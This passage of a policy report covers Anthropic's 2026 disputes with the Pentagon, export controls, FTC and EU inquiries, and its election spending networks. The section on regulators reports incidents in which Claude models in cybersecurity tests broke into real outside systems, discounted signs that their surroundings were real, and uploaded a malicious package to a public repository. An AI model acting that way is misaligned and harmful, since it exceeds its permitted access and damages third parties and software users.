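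Around the same time, the White House budget office began preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA started deploying it, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which was then defending its exclusion of Anthropic in court.

The court names only Amodei among Anthropic's participants in the meeting. Policy staff may have arranged it or given some of the earlier briefings, as is normal in their jobs, but their part is not documented. The model seems a likelier explanation for the change than their work, because the lobbyists were also available in February, when the administration had no comparable reason to talk.

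The meeting did not settle the Pentagon dispute, but it showed that one part of the government could seek Anthropic's help while another treated the company as a security risk, a division that a policy team can use. Anthropic's lawyers also gained an argument from it, because Lin later cited the cooperation over Mythos as a reason to doubt that officials really feared sabotage.

### The export controls of June

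On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the company shut off all access to both models late that evening.

The order covered foreign nationals wherever they were, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). An AI company usually knows a customer's email address and payment details but not their citizenship. If an American hospital had 500 staff on one Claude account, Anthropic would have had to find out which of them were foreign before it could let the others continue. To be sure of complying, it blocked everyone, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic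 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic first got permission to partially restore Mythos 5. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the controls on both models after the company added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

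Lobbyists are most likely to have mattered in this episode. Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying report lists contact with Commerce, although that may have concerned chip exports. If the lobbyists took part, they probably helped most by finding out which safeguards Lutnick's staff would accept, and engineers then had to build those safeguards.

Commerce and Anthropic could settle in under three weeks because the company could meet the government's objection by changing its product. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up a right to refuse, which no product change could achieve. The June controls look less like a grudge against one company than the February orders do, since the government also delayed OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios. It did so even though OpenAI had better relations with the administration and a contract with the Pentagon.

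### Two courts reach opposite conclusions

Lin decided the California case on 27 August, almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company by two votes to one. The two cases involved many of the same events but different laws.

| Subject | District court in California, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
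| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |
| Notice to the company | Should have come before the penalties | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Orders of 27 February and designation unlawful | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain upheld |

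Lin relied heavily on the government's concessions. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a secret way into models already in use, and undisputed evidence showed that it had none. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model. The government's only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin found that this distrust came mainly from the company's statements to the press.

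The government's best answer was that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, but officials punished Anthropic only after it rejected the contract, so the contract could have been the real cause. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever it had signed, and accepting the terms would not have removed that concern.

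Heck, the policy chief, had not persuaded Hegseth, but her account of the February meeting, which she had attended, helped to convince a judge. It was undisputed, and it showed that Hegseth had said nothing about Claude being unsafe, insecure or open to tampering. The respectful tone of Amodei's emails also helped, because it made it hard for the government to argue that the private negotiations had destroyed its trust.

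Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, criticised the decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

Two of the appeals judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, took a similar view. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that any person will "manipulate" how a product works. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority concluded that the Pentagon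 had reason to doubt that Claude would perform as needed.

The record in California makes both points look weaker. One refusal the government cited there involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the orders of 27 February that the company did not object to Claude's use in the military operation.

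The majority's reasoning also raises the question of why the Pentagon didn't exclude other suppliers. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every large AI model has those faults. The Pentagon had cleared models from OpenAI and xAI for classified work, so unpredictability alone can't explain why it excluded only Anthropic's. Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract does explain it, and the case largely depends on whether such a refusal is a security risk or an ordinary failure to agree on terms.

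The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented on whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. She had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing.

The September ruling did not overturn Lin's decision against the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, because her court falls under a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. But the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, and that exclusion affects Anthropic's defence business most directly.

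### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The 2018 law lets an agency delay those steps only for an urgent national security reason.

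The September opinion lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one, from Thayer, supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, former judges, Catholic theologians, employees of OpenAI and Google, civil liberties groups and industry associations. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's policy team assembled this coalition, though a policy team is well placed to do so, and many of these groups had their own reasons to take part. CCIA, one of the industry associations, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Some of CCIA's members sell technology to the government and could face the same treatment.

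The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, an article in the legal journal Lawfare, that the full court would probably rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. Those cases show that it is willing to do this, but they are weak evidence of the odds without a count of the requests it turned down.

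### Regulators ask about escaped agents

Anthropic's next disputes began with its own disclosures, between July and September 2026, of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

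The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could be expensive and might force it to change how it designs models.

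The FTC has no special law on AI safety and is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A company can deceive customers by promising a level of care that it does not provide. This theory is awkward for Anthropic because its reputation for safety is central to its case in Washington and its sales. As it tells legislators and customers more about its safeguards, it gives the FTC more statements to compare with what happened.

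In Europe, the Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, and Reuters carried the report. In August the Commission had gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Some lawyers think that a research exemption puts the tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, European law would cover a model only once it is on sale, so a break-in by the model during development would be exempt.

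Nothing in the public record shows what Anthropic's policy staff did about either inquiry, or what part Cuéllar, who manages the company's relations with governments, played in them. US lobbying reports would not show this, because they cover neither answers to a subpoena nor talks with the European Commission. Lawyers usually lead the response to a subpoena, and safety engineers have to explain how a test went wrong.

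### How much could a Washington presence achieve?

The Pentagon dispute can be read as proof that Anthropic needed more people in Washington. The company relied on its chief executive to negotiate by email, and its in-house lobbyists reported no contact with the Defense Department in the quarter when Hegseth blacklisted it. Claude was popular with defence staff, but nobody turned that popularity into support from the department's leaders. People with long-standing relationships there might have learned earlier how angry officials were about the press coverage, or found wording that both sides could accept. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that the two sides were close to agreeing on such wording.

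It can also be read as showing that such people would have made no difference. Anthropic had lobbyists and well-connected Republican firms, and its future policy chief was in the room with Hegseth, but it still lost. No lobbyist could have offered what Hegseth demanded, because Amodei had decided the company would not give it. Trump issued his order while Anthropic still had more than an hour to change its mind.

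June is a better test of the expansion than February, when Anthropic had not yet announced it. By June the company had a larger team and was spending more on lobbying than ever before, but Commerce still restricted its models. The team may have helped get the controls lifted sooner, but the only documented reason for lifting them is the added safeguards.

On this evidence, a Washington presence helps Anthropic most when officials want something the company can provide, such as a model that finds security flaws or a safeguard against misuse. It helps much less once a president has publicly committed himself to a position. Only the courts gave Anthropic substantial protection against the orders of 27 February, and they left the Pentagon's own exclusion in place.

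Lin's findings suggest that the effect of contact with officials depends on the kind of contact, whereas both readings also assume that more contact helps or at worst does nothing. The private talks stayed polite until the end, and in her view Anthropic's public criticism brought the punishment. Public argument is a large part of a policy team's work, so a bigger team could provoke officials as well as reassure them. Anthropic could reduce that risk by saying less in public, but Lin held that the Constitution protects the company from having to make that choice.

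## Election spending and contact with candidates

In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to an advocacy group, its employees could give to a company political action committee (PAC), and Dario Amodei donated $1 million of his own money. By law, only the employees' and Amodei's money could go to campaigns, though news reports often described the company's gift as campaign money.

### What the law allows

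Federal law bars corporations from giving to candidates for Congress or the presidency. Most corporations can give unlimited sums to a super PAC, a committee that buys election advertising without coordinating with candidates. Anthropic cannot, because the law bars federal contractors from giving to any federal candidate, party or political committee. This ban has applied to the company since its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*.

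Contractors' employees may donate as they like. A contractor may also give to a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can do some election work as long as this is not its main activity. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors. If it gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC lists the nonprofit as the donor, not the people or companies that funded the nonprofit.

| Route | Whose money | Limit | What it can pay for | Public record of the donor |
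|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to a 501(c)(4) | The company's | None | Public education and policy work | Only if the donor or the group discloses it |
| Company PAC | Employees' | $5,000 per person a year | Gifts to candidates | Yes |
| Donation to a super PAC | An individual's | None | Election advertising | Yes |

A contractor could try to evade the ban by giving to a nonprofit that passes the money to a super PAC. Craig Holman of the watchdog group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that earmarking a gift this way would be illegal, but that the Federal Election Commission ignores the practice. One contractor that gave $300,000 directly to a super PAC in the 2020 elections paid a fine of only $56,000.

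### Public First Action

Two former members of Congress, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart, launched Public First Action in late 2025 to support AI safeguards. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the group on 12 February 2026 and another $20 million on 21 July.

The press widely reported the first gift as campaign money. Rozen (2026) wrote in the Reuters article *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* that Anthropic would spend it to back candidates. Anthropic's announcement was vague on this point. In April, Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, reported in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* that, according to a spokesperson, the company had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked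 whether the gift broke the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. In July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the restriction applied to both gifts and covered federal, state and local elections.

Some of the confusion comes from the similar names of Public First Action, a nonprofit, and Public First, a super PAC. Two more super PACs, one for each party, buy the advertising. The figures below come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), which use federal filings.

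| Body | Type | Main sources of money | Spending on federal races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | Nonprofit | Anthropic, $40 million; other donors mostly undisclosed | Gave the three super PACs about $24.3 million |
| Public First | Super PAC | Anthropic staff, including Amodei | None; passed its money on |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Super PAC for Democrats | Public First Action, $15.4 million; Public First, $4.05 million | $18.49 million |
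| Defending Our Values PAC | Super PAC for Republicans | Public First Action, $7.94 million; Public First, $300,000 | $7.88 million |

Anthropic's $40 million therefore went to the nonprofit, and the two party super PACs spent the campaign money. The claim in Citation Needed's *Public First* that the whole network is "funded chiefly" by Anthropic is doubtful. By 30 June the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only $20 million of that came from Anthropic. The other donors had given more than the total the super PACs received from the nonprofit by the end of September.

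Still, Anthropic's money can help the group's election work without paying for it. Without that money, other donors would have had to fund more of the polling, events and policy staff, leaving less of their money for elections. The restricted gifts also raise the amount the group can legally spend on elections. Lawyers usually interpret the rule on a nonprofit's main activity to mean that election work must stay below half of its spending, so spending $40 million on public education allows the group to spend almost $40 million more on elections.

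Some public education resembles campaigning. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like" Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking viewers to urge him to defend AI safeguards. The advertisement did not tell anyone how to vote, so the tax authorities may not count it as election work. Anthropic has published only a short summary of the terms of its gifts, so it is unclear whether those terms would permit an advertisement like this.

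Transformer argued that the misunderstanding probably helped the group. Politicians and donors who thought Anthropic was paying for campaigns had reason to expect it to spend many millions more, and Anthropic let them believe it for two months.

### AnthroPAC and personal donations

Anthropic registered its employee PAC, AnthroPAC, on 3 April 2026. Employees can voluntarily contribute up to $5,000 each per year to the PAC, which supports candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* instead gives $5,000 as the limit per candidate. The newspaper seems to have confused two rules, since federal law also limits an established PAC to $5,000 per candidate in each election.

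AnthroPAC is similar to the PACs of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Its board has members from both parties, and Jared Powell, one of Anthropic's in-house lobbyists, reportedly holds a post in the PAC. Such arrangements are common, but they mean that someone who asks legislators for support may also help run a committee that gives them money.

If 200 employees each gave the maximum, AnthroPAC would collect only $1 million a year, one-fifteenth of what Jobs and Democracy spent on a single candidate. A $5,000 contribution to a candidate buys little advertising, but the candidate receives it directly and knows who sent it.

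Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Five other Anthropic employees gave it almost $2.2 million. Together, these donations made up nearly two thirds of the $4.91 million Public First had raised by the end of September. Public First gave most of its money to Jobs and Democracy, which spent about four fifths of its budget on the congressional candidate Alex Bores. Much of Amodei's donation therefore probably helped pay for that campaign, which Anthropic could not legally have funded.

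Another co-founder, Tom Brown, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, also found that Brown had given $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Blackburn led the Senate's removal of the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Shultz noted that Brown had not given to Republican candidates before and began while Anthropic was trying to win over the Trump administration. The timing is consistent with the donations being part of that effort but doesn't prove they were.

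### Leading the Future

Public First's main opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national law that would override state AI laws. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors.

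In February a spokesperson told Reuters that the network had raised $125 million, and Bloomberg Government reported that it planned to spend that much during the year. By April the network had disclosed $50 million in donations. That month, Transformer warned that Public First might be even more "outgunned" than people thought.

The two sides spent similar amounts on the federal races. Leading the Future and its allies had spent $27.9 million by 6 November, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the politics of AI. The Public First network's two party super PACs spent $26.4 million. The actual gap may be wider, because press reports gave a higher figure than the filings for Leading the Future's largest race in November. But the network spent far less than $125 million on congressional races, and it finished the elections with just over $20 million in the bank.

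Both networks have been criticised for withholding information from voters. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised it for funding super PACs, which would otherwise have to disclose where their money came from. Leading the Future named its donors but may have hidden which suppliers it paid. The Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that the network's two party super PACs had sent more than 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware corporations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

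### The Bores race

The two networks' most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law.

Leading the Future attacked first. By 19 February it had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and Jobs and Democracy responded with $450,000 in his support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the vote in June, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him and Jobs and Democracy about $15 million for him. (These sums come to over $23 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million from the same kind of records, perhaps by a different method.)

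Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim to have defeated Bores, who had written a law it disliked, but the winner did not oppose such laws. Public First had outspent its rival by almost two to one, but the candidate it backed most heavily lost.

It is hard to know how the spending affected the result. Bores might have lost by more without Public First's help, or he might have won if neither network had taken part. Voters also had many reasons to prefer one of two Democrats with similar views on AI. Still, $15 million did not guarantee a primary victory in one district, and $8 million in attacks on Bores did not stop his main rival from campaigning on AI safety.

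### The November results

In November, the Democrats backed by the Public First network did well, but the Republicans did badly. The table shows the results Gage lists for candidates the network backed and the spending reported in federal filings.

| Candidate | Party | Race | Network's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manny Rutinel | Democratic | Colorado, 8th district | $599,445 against his opponent | Won |
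| Brian Poindexter | Democratic | Ohio, 7th district | $570,204 | Won |
| Bob Brooks | Democratic | Pennsylvania, 7th district | $263,250 | Won |
| Scott Wiener | Democratic | California, 11th district | None listed | Won |
| Pete Ricketts | Republican | Nebraska, Senate | $262,625 | Won |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Texas, 35th district | $1.49 million | Lost |
| Rhett Marques | Republican | Alabama, 2nd district | $959,908 | Lost |
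| Alexandra Mealer | Republican | Texas, 9th district | $904,612 | Lost |
| Scott Singer | Republican | Florida, 25th district | $857,426 | Lost |

More than half of Defending Our Values' spending went to the four Republicans who lost. Some of that money was spent on primaries. De La Cruz and Mealer both won their nominations in run-offs, so the network may have helped them reach the general election.

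Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, the California bills that Anthropic had negotiated over, and he will now be able to write federal law. But the network reported no spending on his race in its filings, so its support may have been only an endorsement.

Ricketts is a poor example of the network's influence. Defending Our Values had spent about $250,000 on him before his primary, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In the general election, the cryptocurrency industry spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, roughly fifty times as much.

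The results followed party lines so closely that they are little evidence of the effect of AI money. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most Republicans supported by either Public First or Leading the Future lost. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future, the industry's network, supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Singer. Moskowitz won, in line with his party's national gains.

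Win rates are also a poor guide to the effect of spending, because a network can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC network, announced that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. There is even less evidence of what AI groups' money can do in a close general election, because only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to such races by late October, according to Sledge.

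Public opinion may have mattered more than either network. In one poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, noted that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. This was not a victory for Anthropic, which wants more data centres and stricter rules on the models that run in them. Some of the new members who ran against the AI industry may oppose the company on data centres but agree with it on regulating models.

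Political money can also change how elected politicians behave. A senator who never faces an attack from an AI super PAC may still vote differently for fear of one. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency PACs' power in Congress depended on this kind of fear, and that their losses in November weakened it. The new Congress's votes on AI bills in 2027 will provide some evidence about the AI networks' influence. But if members backed by Public First vote for safety rules, it will be hard to tell whether the money influenced them or the network chose people who already agreed with it. Some of its candidates had little public record on AI and would make a better test. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* names Mealer and the Texas Democrat Colin Allred as examples, though the network said that both had expressed strong views in private.

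### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of self-interest

In February Anthropic (2026) said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. It cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and argued that opponents of regulation had vast resources while its supporters had little organisation. In July it repeated Amodei's call to go beyond transparency rules, and said its second gift was meant to make voters and politicians pay more attention to AI policy.

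The company denied that these policies were for its own benefit, saying that effective regulation would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less." It also said that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, so that the rules would not hold back small companies.

Critics respond that the company is paying to promote rules that suit it. David Sacks has made a similar charge of regulatory capture since 2025. The company's defence does not cover chip export controls, which were among the policies it listed in February but do not subject Anthropic to new scrutiny. The gifts also strengthened a group whose main opponent received donations from OpenAI's president and investors.

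Self-interest does not explain everything Anthropic funded. In February it opposed a federal override of state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards, a position that could leave it subject to different rules in many states. An AI company that only wanted low costs would have done better to support Leading the Future. Anthropic also announced both gifts publicly, although it could have given anonymously.

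### Briefing the candidates for 2028

On 2 October 2026, a month before the midterms, Anthropic advertised for someone to run a "presidential engagement program" for the 2028 election. The successful applicant will identify likely candidates in both parties, offer to teach them and their advisers about AI policy "on equal terms", and prepare Anthropic's executives to meet them. The programme will also include planning for the parties' conventions and platforms, and for the transition, when a president-elect chooses staff and sets priorities.

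The job also covers briefings for candidates for Congress and for state and local office, and "field programs" that organise citizens around AI policy in selected states and districts. The same person will manage the company's political giving, including AnthroPAC and corporate contributions "where the law permits". Federal law bars contractors from making such contributions, but some states let companies give to candidates for state office. Anthropic was preparing to give directly in some state elections, although it had barred Public First Action from using Anthropic's gifts in them.

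The company promises to choose whom to support using written criteria on AI safety and "democratic governance". Staff will work with the government relations teams to apply the criteria and make recommendations to the PAC's board and the company's leaders. The notice does not include the criteria, and their wording will affect which candidates qualify. They might require only that a candidate take catastrophic risks from AI seriously, or they might require support for Anthropic's preferred bill, which would exclude a candidate who wanted stricter rules. It is also unclear how the company would treat someone who favours strict testing of AI models but opposes new data centres.

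Companies often deal with presidential campaigns through their government affairs staff, but Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, said he had not seen a programme as formal as Anthropic's. He thought its aim was "shaping or staving off" regulation (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*). "Shaping" is more accurate, because Anthropic has asked for more regulation than the current administration wants. Katie Harbath, who runs a technology policy consultancy, saw the programme as a way to build relationships with whoever occupies the White House in 2029. Anthropic has reason to want such relationships after its year of disputes with President Trump's administration.

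The programme could help candidates, few of whom have advisers who understand frontier models. But the person running the briefings will also help decide which candidates receive money. Anthropic can brief all candidates equally, but it plans to fund only those who meet its criteria, and a candidate who disagrees with the company during a briefing will know this.
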